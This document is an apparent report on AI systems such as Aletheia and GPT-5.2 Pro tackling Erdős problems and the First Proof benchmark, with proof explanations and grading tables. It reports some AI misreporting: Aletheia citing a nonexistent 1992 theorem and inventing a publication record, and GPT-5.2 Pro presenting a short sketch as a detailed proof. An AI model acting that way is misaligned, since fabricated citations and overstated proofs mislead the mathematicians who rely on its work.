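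Aletheia suggested studying the set of all triples (a₀, a₁, a₂) for which the inequality holds, which it called a dual set. Geometrically, these triples describe planes that lie above a curved surface. It also proposed that the set is closed under geometric means, so multiplying two triples entry by entry and taking square roots gives another triple in the set. The triple for all the neighbours is a geometric mean of triples that each depend on one neighbour, so the problem reduces to a single neighbour. Aletheia then sketched a further reduction to the case where this neighbour's two weights are equal.

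Lee and Seo call Aletheia's output "closer to an incomplete proof sketch than a complete proof". They filled in the details, and for two of the main steps they kept only its statements and found their own proofs. Their proof that the dual set is closed under geometric means, for example, needs little more than the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Other models received the same prompt but returned nothing Lee and Seo found useful.

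They also used Harmonic's Aristotle to formalize the proof of the second theorem in Lean. Setting the weights of one kind of molecule to zero turns that theorem into the first one, so the checked result implies both lower bounds. The Lean check covers the final argument, including the parts people wrote, but not Aletheia's original sketch.

### A sharper bound for an existing proof

Aletheia did a much smaller part of the work for a paper on robust Markov decision processes, which model decisions under uncertain probabilities. Five computer scientists had shown that an algorithm for these problems is fast if a claim from number theory holds. The claim limits how widely certain combinations of numbers can spread across the intervals between successive powers of 2.

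The number theorist Carlo Pagano proved enough of it for their purpose with Siegel's lemma, a classical tool that at first seems to have little to do with the question. He then added the problem to an internal benchmark. According to Feng and colleagues, Aletheia found an independent argument, also based on Siegel's lemma, that gave a better bound than any from the mathematicians or the other models. The published paper uses Aletheia's argument, although Pagano's weaker bound was enough to show that the algorithm is fast.

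## Erdős problems solved by Aletheia and by OpenAI's models

From 2 to 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on all 700 Erdős problems that Thomas Bloom's website then marked as open. That month, two friends in their early twenties started giving GPT-5.2 problems from the same list. Both efforts led to new proofs, but also turned up proofs of results that mathematicians had published years earlier.

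### How the list works

Bloom started the list in early 2023 for private use, because it was hard to keep track of which problems were already solved. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) explains that Erdős had scattered them over more than a thousand papers and stated some so vaguely that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version. Since August 2025, each problem's page has had a comment thread where professionals and amateurs work together. Between January 2024 and August 2025, Bloom marked 111 open problems as solved, some because a reader had found an old proof.

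Old proofs go unnoticed partly because their authors did not know they were solving an Erdős problem. Feng and colleagues mention problem 707 in their paper on the December run. Marshall Hall had disproved this conjecture with an offhand example in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it.

Language models are good at finding such papers. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), from OpenAI, reports that 685 problems were open at the end of October 2025 and lists ten for which GPT-5 had found a published solution. GPT-5 had also found partial results on ten others. Bloom objected on X to how OpenAI's staff had announced these finds, because "open" meant only that he knew of no paper with a solution.

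### From 700 problems to 13

Aletheia's own verifier made the first cut, and mathematicians graded what was left:

| Stage | Number | Share of graded answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems marked open | 700 | |
| Answers that the verifier passed | 212 | |
| Answers too ambiguous to grade | 12 | |
| Graded answers | 200 | 100% |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
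| Correct and about the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

These figures do not show how many correct proofs the verifier rejected. Most graders were not specialists in the relevant fields. They sorted the answers quickly and passed 27 candidates to a smaller group of experts, who consulted outside specialists when a proof was correct but might not be new.

Experts could disagree about whether a proof was correct. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first proof for problem 1051. Four accepted it, but the fifth rejected it because an important step relied on unspecified "standard comparison theorems". They still disagreed after a debate, so the paper includes a proof from a later run instead.

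A Lean proof would have settled that dispute, but it would not have helped with the slowest part of the work, which was finding out whether each solution was new and whether it answered the question Erdős had meant. Aletheia correctly solved problem 75 as stated on the website, where Bloom had accurately copied it from a 1995 paper. But outside experts pointed out that Erdős had misstated the question in that paper, so the solution did not count among the 13.

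The number of new solutions also shrank. Feng and colleagues at one point had nine, and by 5 February 2026 they had four. Every loss came from earlier literature and none from a mathematical error. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, still gives the older split of five new solutions and eight from the literature. The current one is four and nine:

| Problem | Aletheia's result | Earlier solution | Status |
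| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 652 | New solution | None found | Solved |
| 1051 | New solution | None found | Solved, with a Lean proof |
| 654 | New answer to one version | None found | Solved as the website stated it |
| 1040 | New answer to one of two questions | None found | First question solved |
| 397 | Independent rediscovery | Chinese contest problem, 2012 | Solved |
| 659 | Independent rediscovery | Adam Sheffer's blog, 2014 | Solved |
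| 935 | Independent rediscovery, one of three questions | Website comment, November 2025 | Second question solved |
| 1089 | Independent rediscovery | Bannai and Bannai, 1981 | Solved |
| 333 | Found in the literature | Erdős and Newman, 1977 | Solved |
| 591 | Found in the literature | Schipperus and, independently, Darby | Solved |
| 705 | Found in the literature | O'Donnell, around 2000 | Solved |
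| 992 | Found in the literature | Berkes and Philipp, 1994 | Solved |
| 1105 | Found in the literature | A 2005 paper and an unpublished one by Yuan | Solved |

Thirteen out of 700 is just under 2%, and four out of 700 is about 0.6%. The Decoder's similar success rate of one to two percent comes from a database of AI attempts. According to the database's website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, "solved" means only that a model claimed to have a solution.

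In May 2026 a separate DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5%), at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. The team considered only problems that already had a formal statement, according to Quanta Magazine.

### Problem 1051

Feng and colleagues think that the right expert could easily have solved any of the four new problems, with the possible exception of 1051. It concerns an increasing sequence of positive integers a₁ < a₂ < a₃ < … that grows very fast. For some number c above 1, every aₙ from some point on must be at least c^(2ⁿ). The question is whether the sum

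1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + 1/(a₃a₄) + …

is then always irrational. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked this in a 1980 book and expected the answer to be yes.

For some sequences the answer is easy to see. If aₙ = 2^(2ⁿ), the sequence begins 4, 16, 256, 65,536, and the sum is 1/2⁶ + 1/2¹² + 1/2²⁴ + …. In binary, the sum has a 1 in places 6, 12, 24, 48 and so on, and a 0 everywhere else. The gaps between the 1s keep growing, so the digits never repeat in a cycle and the sum is irrational, but a general sequence has no such pattern.

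Aletheia's proof assumes that the sum is a fraction p/q and derives a contradiction. Let Pₙ be the product a₁a₂…aₙ, and let Rₙ be the part of the sum that starts with 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁). Multiplying the whole sum by qPₙ gives a whole number. It also turns every term before Rₙ into a whole number, because Pₙ contains both factors of the term's denominator. The rest, qPₙRₙ, must therefore be a whole number too, and since it is positive, it is at least 1 for every n. If PₙRₙ tends to zero, this is a contradiction and the proof is complete.

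This would be simple if aₙ were always close to L^(2ⁿ) for some fixed L above 1. The exponents 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ add up to almost 2 · 2ⁿ, so Pₙ would be about L^(2·2ⁿ). The first term of Rₙ is far larger than the rest, so Rₙ would be about L^(−3·2ⁿ). The product PₙRₙ would be about L^(−2ⁿ), which tends to zero. In the example above, P₃ is 2¹⁴ and R₃ is about 2⁻²⁴, so their product is below 1/1,000.

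But the condition in the problem sets only a minimum rate of growth, and a sequence might make sudden jumps. The proof rules these out by using the assumption that the sum is p/q. Each term 1/(aₖaₖ₊₁) is at most 1/aₖ − 1/aₖ₊₁, and adding these differences shows that Rₙ₊₁ is at most 1/aₙ₊₁. If aₙ is at least 2, it follows that

1/(qPₙ) ≤ Rₙ = 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁) + Rₙ₊₁ ≤ (3/2)/aₙ₊₁.

So aₙ₊₁ is at most (3/2)qPₙ, and no term can be much larger than the product of all the terms before it. Multiplying by Pₙ gives Pₙ₊₁ ≤ (3/2)q · Pₙ². The ratio log Pₙ/2ⁿ can therefore increase only by amounts that shrink quickly, so it approaches a limit. The numbers aₙ^(1/2ⁿ) then also approach a limit L, and the growth condition makes L greater than 1. The sequence therefore has the regular growth that the simple case needed, and the contradiction follows.

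The proof contained one minor error, a strict inequality that should have allowed equality. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate and one of the paper's authors, later formalized the solution in Lean. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 1051* gives the formal statement.

### The later generalization

Aletheia's estimates were rough, which suggested that a stronger theorem was possible. Barreto, Kang and colleagues (2026) found the limit in *Irrationality of rapidly converging series*. Suppose log aₙ grows like θⁿ instead of 2ⁿ. Then log Pₙ is about θ/(θ − 1) times log aₙ, while Rₙ is about aₙ to the power −(1 + θ). For θ = 2, these factors are the 2 and 3 in the calculation above. The product PₙRₙ still tends to zero if θ/(θ − 1) is smaller than 1 + θ, which is the same as θ² > θ + 1 and holds when θ is larger than the golden ratio, φ ≈ 1.618.

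They proved that the sum is irrational whenever aₙ^(1/φⁿ) tends to infinity. They also proved that for any number C above 1, there is a sequence with a rational sum for which aₙ^(1/φⁿ) tends to C.

The same result covers sums whose denominators are products of d consecutive terms, with the positive solution of ψᵈ = ψᵈ⁻¹ + 1 replacing the golden ratio. For d = 1, the solution is ψ = 2. Erdős had already proved that case, as he recalls in *Irrationality of Certain Series* (1988). Sylvester's sequence 2, 3, 7, 43, … shows that the condition for d = 1 cannot be much weaker, because the reciprocals of its terms sum to 1.

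The mathematicians first weakened the growth condition and moved from two consecutive terms to d. They gave this theorem to Gemini Deep Think, which proposed a further generalization, with different powers of the terms in the denominator, and proved it together with Aletheia. The mathematicians then found the sequences with rational sums and used an idea from an older paper by Erdős to weaken the conditions again.

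### The other new answers

Problem 652 concerns how many different distances separate each of n points in the plane from the others. The question is, roughly, whether only a limited number of points can have fewer than a fixed multiple of √n such distances. Aletheia showed that this is true by drawing circles around the points with few distances and applying a known theorem about how often points can lie on curves. It cited a nonexistent 1992 version of the theorem with the wrong exponents, but the argument still worked when the team substituted the real theorem, which János Pach and Micha Sharir published in 1998. GPT-5.2 Pro later solved the problem in a similar way using a more recent result.

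Problem 654 also concerns distances. If no four of n points lie on a circle, must some point have almost n different distances to the others? Aletheia's counterexample puts half the points on each axis, in mirror-image pairs such as (0, 3ᵏ) and (0, −3ᵏ) or (2ʲ, 0) and (−2ʲ, 0). Each point on one axis is equally far from both members of any pair on the other, so no point has more than about three quarters of n different distances to the others. Because the coordinates are powers of 3 on one axis and powers of 2 on the other, no circle passes through four of the points. Erdős himself had called the question "perhaps too optimistic". An earlier version of the problem also requires that no three points lie on a line, and Aletheia's answer to that version was wrong.

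Problem 1040 concerns polynomials with leading coefficient 1 whose roots all lie in a given set F of complex numbers. Each polynomial has a region where its absolute value is below 1. Erdős and two co-authors asked whether the smallest possible area of this region depends only on the transfinite diameter of F, a standard measure of how large a set is. Aletheia found two sets with transfinite diameter zero but different smallest areas. For the first, the area is always at least π/4. The second splits into two clusters, and moving them apart makes the area arbitrarily small. Aletheia's argument for the problem's follow-up question was incorrect.

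The team's experts judged that none of these four results would make a research paper by itself, and that some are at the level of student exercises. Problem 1051 became a paper only after the generalization.

### Rediscoveries and "subconscious plagiarism"

When Aletheia produced a proof that was already in the literature, the team searched its reasoning log for signs that it had looked up the old solution, and counted the result as an independent rediscovery if they found none. This check cannot detect whether the model learned the solution during training, a risk that Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism".

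The suspicion is strongest for problem 1089, which is to find how many points in d-dimensional space guarantee n different distances. Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai had answered it in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked it. Aletheia's log contains many references to that paper's sequel but none to the paper itself.

For problem 935, Aletheia showed that the product of three consecutive numbers, n(n + 1)(n + 2), can contain an unusually large part made up of repeated prime factors. After the paper appeared, Wouter van Doorn, a regular on Bloom's website, pointed out that he had posted the same construction under problem 367 on 20 November 2025. The team could rule out copying because he posted it after the model's training data ended and the log contained no visit to the page. The result still lost its place among the new solutions because van Doorn had been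 first.

A 2014 blog post essentially contained the solution to problem 659, but it omitted the check of one possible arrangement of four points. In the remaining five cases, Aletheia only identified a published or otherwise known result that answered the question. One of the two papers needed for problem 1105 was already on Bloom's page for it, but Aletheia invented a publication record for that paper.

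Feng and colleagues find this amount of duplication very unusual for human research. They attribute it to many of the solutions being so simple that nobody would have noticed them if a person had found them. They think it plausible that people had also found the remaining "new" solutions years ago and never bothered to publish them. Mirsky's forgotten theorem on square-free numbers, which anticipated Axiom's dead-ends paper, was a more substantial result than most of these solutions.

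### GPT-5.2 Pro and problem 728

Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, met on a Discord server about AI. They noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they learned to make problems sound easier than they were. Price asked one chatbot session for a solution, gave the result to a fresh session to check, and repeated this until the argument seemed to work. Aletheia automates a similar loop.

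Their first apparent success was problem 333, which Barreto announced on Christmas morning as the first that a language model had solved on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Feng and colleagues explain that this correction came from the DeepMind team, which knew of the paper because Aletheia had found it earlier that month. Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

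On 4 January, the pair obtained a solution to problem 728, and this time nobody found an earlier one. The problem asks how far a + b can exceed n if a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!. For example, 7! · 5! divides 10! · 2!, and the excess, a + b − n, is 2. Without further conditions the excess can be arbitrarily large, so a and b must both stay below a fixed fraction of n. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* shows that even then, the excess can be about any chosen multiple of log n, for infinitely many n.

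The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that the excess is k. The condition then becomes

(m + k choose k) divides (2m choose m).

In the example, m = 5 and k = 2, and 21 divides 252. The proof uses a theorem of Ernst Kummer to compare the prime factors of the two sides. According to the theorem, the number of times a prime p divides (2m choose m) is the number of carries when adding m to itself in base p. In binary, 5 is 101, and adding it to itself takes two carries, so 252 is divisible by 4 but not by 8.

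A digit of at least p/2 always causes a carry, and in most numbers a large share of the digits are that big. So (2m choose m) usually contains many factors of each small prime. The left side can have too many factors of p only if one of the numbers m + 1 to m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of p, which is rare. Counting the unsuitable values between M and 2M shows that they do not fill the interval when M is large, so some m works for all small primes at once. Larger primes cause no difficulty.

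Erdős and Carl Pomerance had used similar arguments. Pomerance had proved that for a fixed k, the single number m + k divides (2m choose m) for almost all m. After the AI proof appeared, Tao observed that the method allows a much larger excess than a multiple of log n, and Pomerance extended his earlier work to reach similar results.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* calls #728 the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully solved by an AI system on its own. Aletheia's first proof of #1051 was about a month older, but DeepMind delayed publication until late January to finish its checks.

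### The other GPT-5.2 solutions

Variations on the same argument soon solved two related problems, 729 and 401. *A New Frontier in Mathematics* (2026) dates the solution of 729 to 10 January and credits it to the same team, which again used AI and Lean together. Barreto also helped with the GPT-5.2 Pro solution of problem 205, which resembles a heuristic argument that van Doorn had posted on the website.

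Neel Somani, a software engineer and former quantitative researcher, prompted GPT-5.2 Pro on problem 397. According to eWeek's *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem*, Harmonic's Aristotle then formalized the proof in Lean and Tao accepted it. The problem is about the central binomial coefficients, which are the numbers (2m choose m). It asks whether only finitely many products of different ones are equal to each other. The answer is no, because for every k from 3 upwards, the values

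k, 2k − 2, 8k² − 8k + 2 and k − 1, 2k, 8k² − 8k + 1

give two equal products. For k = 3, the coefficients for 3, 4 and 50 have the same product as those for 2, 6 and 49. Once somebody has found the formula, checking it takes a few lines of school algebra.

Aletheia had found the same counterexample in December. Neither system was first, because nearly the same question had appeared in China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. One reader on a forum for contest problems had complained that it was "too easy". eWeek had presented the solution to 397 as new, in contrast to the old solutions that GPT-5 had found in October.

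Somani's next result was problem 281. *Mathematicians confirm that GPT-5.2 Pro solves Erdös problem* (Hüseynzadə, 2026) reports that Bloom's website credited the proof to Somani "using ChatGPT". Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem. An earlier solution to this problem later turned up as well, but it uses a different argument, so Somani's proof was still new.

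| Problem | People who used GPT-5.2 Pro | Relation to earlier work | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 728 | Barreto and Price | Method similar to Erdős's and Pomerance's | Solved, with a Lean proof by Aristotle |
| 729 | Barreto and others | Variation on 728 | Solved, with a Lean proof |
| 401 | Barreto and others | Variation on 728 | Solved |
| 205 | Barreto and others | Similar to van Doorn's heuristic argument | Solved |
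| 397 | Somani | Nearly the same question in a 2012 contest | Solved, with a Lean proof by Aristotle |
| 281 | Somani | Earlier solution by a different argument | Solved |

In early February, Feng and colleagues counted eight problems for which a language model had found a complete new solution without help: 205, 281, 401, 543, 652, 728, 729 and 1051. They included 281 because its proof was new. Of the eight, Aletheia solved only 652 and 1051.

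### What Tao and Bloom made of the results

Tao accepted that the proofs were correct and that, in several cases, AI had found them almost on its own. But according to eWeek, he described the solved problems as the "lowest-hanging fruit", and he warned that people publicize successes and rarely report failures. He also observed that in the early results, the more of the work AI had done, the easier or less original the solution tended to be. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), which looks back from November, shares this view of the January solutions and describes problem 728 as open but minor.

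Bloom had hoped from the start that modern methods would solve the obscure problems and leave a core of difficult ones. He told Quanta Magazine he was surprised that, until OpenAI's unit-distance result in May 2026, most new solutions came from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models, not from the companies. He was less happy about the growing number of AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no one had read, not even the people who posted them.

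By August 2026, the list had 565 solved problems and 652 open ones. That month, in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the research group Epoch AI selected 68 open problems as especially interesting and difficult. Bloom estimated that AI had by then solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. By late autumn, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68.

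## The First Proof test of Aletheia and OpenAI's models

Much of the work on the Erdős problems went into checking whether someone had already published a solution. First Proof largely avoided this difficulty because its questions came from mathematicians who had just answered them and had not shared the answers.

### Ten solved but unpublished questions

Eleven mathematicians, among them the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, set the ten questions and had proved each answer in roughly five pages or less. In the eight days before they released the answers, anyone could try the questions with any AI system, including systems that search the internet.

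The questions were therefore unpublished but already solved. Most were lemmas, smaller results proved on the way to a larger theorem, and *First Proof* says that many would not merit a paper of their own. A system that answers such a question has probably not copied the proof from anywhere. But an expert has already found the question worth asking, stated it precisely and made sure that a short proof exists, which nobody working on an unsolved problem can be sure of. The test also leaves out choosing questions and developing new theories, which the organizers consider most of the important work in modern research.

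Problem 7 came closest to an open problem. Shmuel Weinberger had listed it as open in a 2023 book before solving it with two colleagues.

Some of the answers were not completely secret. Hairer's homepage had for some time included a very short sketch of the proof for problem 1. Problem 9 extends a theorem that Joe Kileel published with two co-authors in 2024, and the main idea for problem 10 appears in a 2016 paper. The organizers had also tried about 20 candidate questions on Google's and OpenAI's models before choosing ten. They opted out of having their chats used for training, but the companies still kept the chats for days or weeks.

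### The public models' two correct answers

On 4 and 5 February the organizers gave the questions to Gemini 3 Deep Think and GPT-5.2 Pro, the best publicly available models at the time, without follow-up prompts. The best answers were correct only for problems 9 and 10. Problem 10 asks for a fast way to solve a large system of equations, and the AI's method needed less computation than the one in Tamara Kolda's official answer. Kolda plans to use parts of it and give better credit to the 2016 paper, which the model had not cited.

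The other answers failed in different ways:

- For problem 1, GPT-5.2 Pro cited Hairer's sketch as if it contained a detailed proof.
- Problem 3 asks for a random process that settles into a distribution given by certain polynomials, without using those polynomials to define the process. The models used a standard recipe that does exactly that.
- For problem 5, the models stated the right theorem but only sketched parts of the proof.
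- For problem 6, GPT-5.2 Pro admitted that it had no answer and proved a smaller fact instead.
- For problem 8, the models found the right local construction but made mistakes when they joined the pieces together.

### OpenAI's ten attempts

OpenAI published its internal model's attempts at all ten problems at midnight, as the deadline passed. The model was still in training, and the attempts came from several versions of it over about a week. The OpenAI researcher James R. Lee recalls that an early version solved problems 9 and 10, the same two that the public models solved. OpenAI estimates that later versions solved at least three more, including problem 6 and, two days after that, problem 4.

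After withdrawing its claim to problem 2, OpenAI gave only its solutions to problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 "a high chance of being correct". Several of the other attempts were still under review on 20 February.

The organizers' rules forbid an AI system from relying on people for mathematical ideas or for help isolating the core of a problem. OpenAI's staff came close to giving such help when they suggested which strategies the model should retry. They also asked the model to expand or clarify parts of a proof after experts had commented on it, and they passed drafts back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting.

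OpenAI concedes that its process fell short of a controlled evaluation. The organizers had hoped for complete transcripts, but OpenAI added an appendix of sample prompts that "aim to simulate" what its staff had typed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the hints contributed to any one proof.

### Aletheia's six answers

Google DeepMind set itself stricter rules, which Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) describe in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*. The team copied the problems into Aletheia word for word. After that, nobody interacted with the agent, even to ask what a sentence in a proof meant. Gemini followed a fixed prompt to check each finished answer once more and write it up as a paper.

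The team ran two versions of Aletheia, A and B, with different base models, and people picked the better of the two answers to each problem. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they drew on their own expertise to choose. They also warn that choosing among many attempts can give "a potentially huge performance advantage", although they read the rules as allowing it. OpenAI also picked the best attempt for some problems, but does not give the exact number of attempts it chose from.

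Both versions of Aletheia answered problems 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10. For problems 1, 3, 4 and 6, Aletheia either reported finding no solution or ran out of time. Version B produced an answer to problem 3, but it failed the final check.

Version A was right on four problems and version B on five, counting the disputed proof of problem 8. Nine of the twelve proofs were therefore correct, a much higher rate than in Aletheia's December run on the Erdős problems, although twelve is a small sample and the problems were different. In one of the three failures, version B misread problem 5 by taking a term in an outdated sense. Misreadings were also common in the December run.

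DeepMind e-mailed its answers to the organizers 52 minutes before the deadline, and Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, later confirmed this. The e-mail also contained the team's first verdicts, several of which turned out to be wrong:

| Proof | Verdict on 13 February | Later verdict | Reason for the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem 7, version B | Probably incorrect | Correct | The proof arrived late and few people on the team knew the field |
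| Problem 8, version A | Correct | Inadequate | Three experts had read it quickly, and a closer reading found gaps |
| Problem 10, version A | Incorrect | Correct | One expert's verdict had reached the lead author garbled |

At the deadline, DeepMind believed that Aletheia had solved five problems. Problem 7 was counted as the sixth only after experts had studied the proof more closely.

### The dispute over problem 8

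Problem 8 is about surfaces in four-dimensional space made of flat faces, like the surface of a polyhedron. The faces must be Lagrangian, meaning that a certain measure of area, the symplectic form, is zero on them. The problem is to determine whether, if exactly four faces meet at every corner, the corners and edges can always be rounded off while keeping the surface Lagrangian.

Version B of Aletheia answered yes. Its proof first smooths the surface near each corner, where the condition on the four faces makes the geometry simple. It then extends the smoothing along the edges and gives an argument that the pieces fit together.

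Five of the seven mathematicians who judged this proof accepted it: three of the four specialists in symplectic geometry and two of the three from neighbouring fields. The other two considered it incomplete, mainly because it gives too little detail about the edges. None of the seven claimed to have found an error. They disagreed about how much detail a proof needs to be "publishable after minor revisions", which was DeepMind's standard for a correct answer.

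The public models had made errors at the same stage. Abouzaid, who set the problem, writes that these errors can be repaired only with long calculations, most of which the human proof was designed to avoid. A sketchy treatment of the edges therefore omits a substantial part of the argument, so the two objections are reasonable.

### The verdicts side by side

The table gives the organizers' assessment of the public models, OpenAI's position on 20 February and DeepMind's final verdicts, with the number of experts who accepted each proof.

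| Problem | Subject | Public models | OpenAI's internal model | Aletheia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Stochastic analysis | Wrong | Not claimed | No answer |
| 2 | Representation theory | Wrong | Withdrawn | Correct (4 of 4) |
| 3 | Algebraic combinatorics | Trivial answer | Not claimed | No answer |
| 4 | Polynomials with real roots | Wrong | Likely correct | No answer |
| 5 | Algebraic topology | Incomplete | Likely correct | Correct (4 of 4) |
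| 6 | Spectral graph theory | No proof | Likely correct | No answer |
| 7 | Lattices in Lie groups | Wrong | Not claimed | Correct (3 of 3) |
| 8 | Symplectic geometry | Flawed | Not claimed | Disputed (5 of 7) |
| 9 | Tensor analysis | Correct | Likely correct | Correct (4 of 4) |
| 10 | Numerical linear algebra | Correct | Likely correct | Correct (2 of 2) |

The text of DeepMind's paper mentions three experts for problems 2 and 5, and its summary table lists four, but the experts were unanimous by either count.

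Between them, the two companies claim to have solved eight of the ten problems. Aletheia's score of six to OpenAI's five does not show that Aletheia was better. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) call the February round an informal experiment in which they neither enforced rules nor graded the answers. DeepMind chose its own judges, some of whom had ties to Google, and OpenAI relied on feedback from experts it does not name.

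### Problem 9, which both solved

Problem 9 starts with at least five arbitrary 3 × 4 matrices. One picks four of them (repeats are allowed, but not the same matrix four times), takes one row from each, and computes the determinant of the resulting 4 × 4 matrix. Each choice of four matrices gives 81 determinants, because each row can be chosen in three ways.

Now suppose each group of 81 determinants is multiplied by an unknown nonzero number λ, which may differ between groups. The question is whether a fixed set of polynomial equations can detect when every λ is a product u · v · w · x, where u depends only on the first matrix chosen, v only on the second, and so on. The equations must not depend on the entries of the matrices, and their degree must not grow with the number of matrices.

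With only two factors and the numbers λ in plain sight, this is easy. The array

| | First column | Second column |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First row | 2 | 3 |
| Second row | 4 | 6 |

splits into row factors 1 and 2 and column factors 2 and 3. One can tell because 2 · 6 − 3 · 4 = 0. A larger array of nonzero numbers splits in this way exactly when all such 2 × 2 determinants, called minors, are zero.

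Aletheia's answer arranges all the multiplied determinants in one large array, with a row for each possible first row and a column for each choice of the other three. Its equations set every 5 × 5 minor of this array to zero, and do the same for the three arrays that single out the second, third or fourth row instead.

If the λ split, these equations hold. Multiplying each factor into the corresponding matrix row then makes every entry of the array an ordinary determinant. Expanding a determinant along its first row gives a sum of four products, each of one entry from that row and a number that depends only on the other three rows. The array therefore has rank at most 4, so all its 5 × 5 minors vanish.

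For the converse, suppose the minors vanish, so all the rows of the array lie in a space of at most four dimensions. The three rows that come from each original matrix span a three-dimensional subspace, and any two such subspaces share at least a plane. By comparing the vectors in that plane, Aletheia shows that exchanging one first matrix for another multiplies λ by the same constant whatever the other three matrices are, which splits off the factor u. Repeating the argument for the other positions gives v, w and x. Aletheia then checks that the constants are consistent by comparing three matrices with the help of two others, and this step requires at least five matrices.

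Kileel's solution and the best public model's answer use the same minors but give different proofs that they work. Kileel's 2024 paper contains the corresponding theorem for three positions, so a system that found it had a good starting point.

### Problem 2, on which they differed

Problem 2 concerns representations, which are ways for a group of matrices to act on a space of functions. Given a representation of a larger group, the problem is to determine whether a single function W works for every representation of a smaller group. W works if there is a second function V, which may differ from case to case, such that a certain integral built from W and V is never zero. The answer is well known if W can also change from case to case, and some of the public models' attempts proved only that easier statement.

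Paul Nelson, who set the problem, identifies the main difficulty as showing that a simpler integral is not zero. For 1 × 1 matrices this integral is essentially a Gauss sum, a classical object in number theory. For example, let χ(1) = χ(4) = 1 and χ(2) = χ(3) = −1, and let ζ = e^(2πi/5), a complex number whose fifth power is 1. The Gauss sum is

ζ − ζ² − ζ³ + ζ⁴ = √5.

The four terms point in different directions in the complex plane, so they might cancel. GPT-5.2 Pro had also reached this stage, and then tried to choose V to make all the terms equal, which would prevent cancellation. Nelson explains that no choice of V makes the terms equal, even for 1 × 1 matrices.

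Aletheia argued by contradiction. In the example, suppose that the sum

χ(1)ζʸ + χ(2)ζ²ʸ + χ(3)ζ³ʸ + χ(4)ζ⁴ʸ

were zero for y = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Fourier analysis breaks any function on the five remainders 0 to 4 into a constant and four waves, and these sums measure the waves. If all four were zero, χ would be constant. But it takes the values 1 and −1, so at least one of the sums is not zero. One is enough, because V can be chosen to match that value of y.

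The general proof replaces the remainders modulo 5 with vectors of remainders modulo a power of a prime. If all the integrals were zero, changing only the finest level of detail in these remainders would not change a certain function. The representation's conductor, a number that measures how much detail the representation depends on, would then be smaller than it actually is.

According to DeepMind's paper, the proof is flawless except that two of its citations should point to specific theorems. OpenAI withdrew its own proof without explaining where the error was.

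### Problems that only one of them claimed

Aletheia used about ten times as much computation on Problem 7 as on any problem it had worked on before. The problem is to determine whether a certain kind of symmetry group containing an element of order 2 can be the fundamental group of a closed manifold whose universal cover has the same rational homology as a single point. The fundamental group describes the loops in a space, and the universal cover is the space you get by unwinding them all.

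The answer is no. Version B's proof assumes that there is such a manifold and maps a finite cover of it to a standard space with nearly the same loops. Let D be the number of times the cover wraps around the standard space. The element of order 2 acts on both spaces but fixes a point only in the standard one, which forces D to be even. But a theorem of Gennadi Kasparov implies that D must be 1 or −1.

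Weinberger had warned that every proof that relies only on finiteness and Poincaré duality, a symmetry in the homology of manifolds, must fail, because other spaces also have these properties. Version B's proof avoids this problem by also using other invariants of manifolds. Version A's proof uses a rule about Euler characteristics that does not hold for infinite spaces in general, an error that Weinberger had also seen in the public models' answers. Aletheia's final check had flagged a problem in that proof but classed it as fixable. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a later study of automatic proof checking, agrees with DeepMind's verdicts and uses Version A's proof as an invalid test case and Version B's as a valid one.

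Only OpenAI claims to have solved Problem 6, which concerns networks of points joined by lines. If each point has a number, the network's energy is the sum, over all lines, of the squared difference between the numbers at the line's two ends. A set S of points is ε-light if the lines joining points in S account for at most a fraction ε of the energy, whatever the numbers are. The question is whether there is a constant c above zero such that every network with n points has an ε-light set of at least cεn points, for every ε between 0 and 1.

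If no lines join the points of S, then S is ε-light for every ε. In a network where lines join all the points to each other, any set of two or more points contains a line, and S is ε-light exactly when it contains at most εn points. So c cannot be larger than 1, and GPT-5.2 Pro had shown in the organizers' test that it cannot be larger than ½. OpenAI's staff were especially pleased with problems 4 and 6 because many of them knew these fields, which also made them better able to judge the proofs.

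### The refereed rounds of June and October

In the second round, the organizers ran every system themselves. Each system had 24 hours to work on ten new problems, with no human input after the start. Only publicly available models could take part, either directly or through a harness, which is software that calls a model many times and checks its work. This rule excluded internal models like the one OpenAI had used in February. The four entrants were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses: one from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, one from UCLA and one from Princeton. Google DeepMind was not among them.

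Axiom had no system in the June or October rounds either. The organizers did not grade any answers in February, so First Proof has not officially scored AxiomProver.

Thirty experts graded the June answers without knowing which system had written them, and at least two read each answer. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. To address the kind of disagreement that had arisen over problem 8, the organizers told the experts to call a gap in a proof minor only if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it and would not need to check the result.

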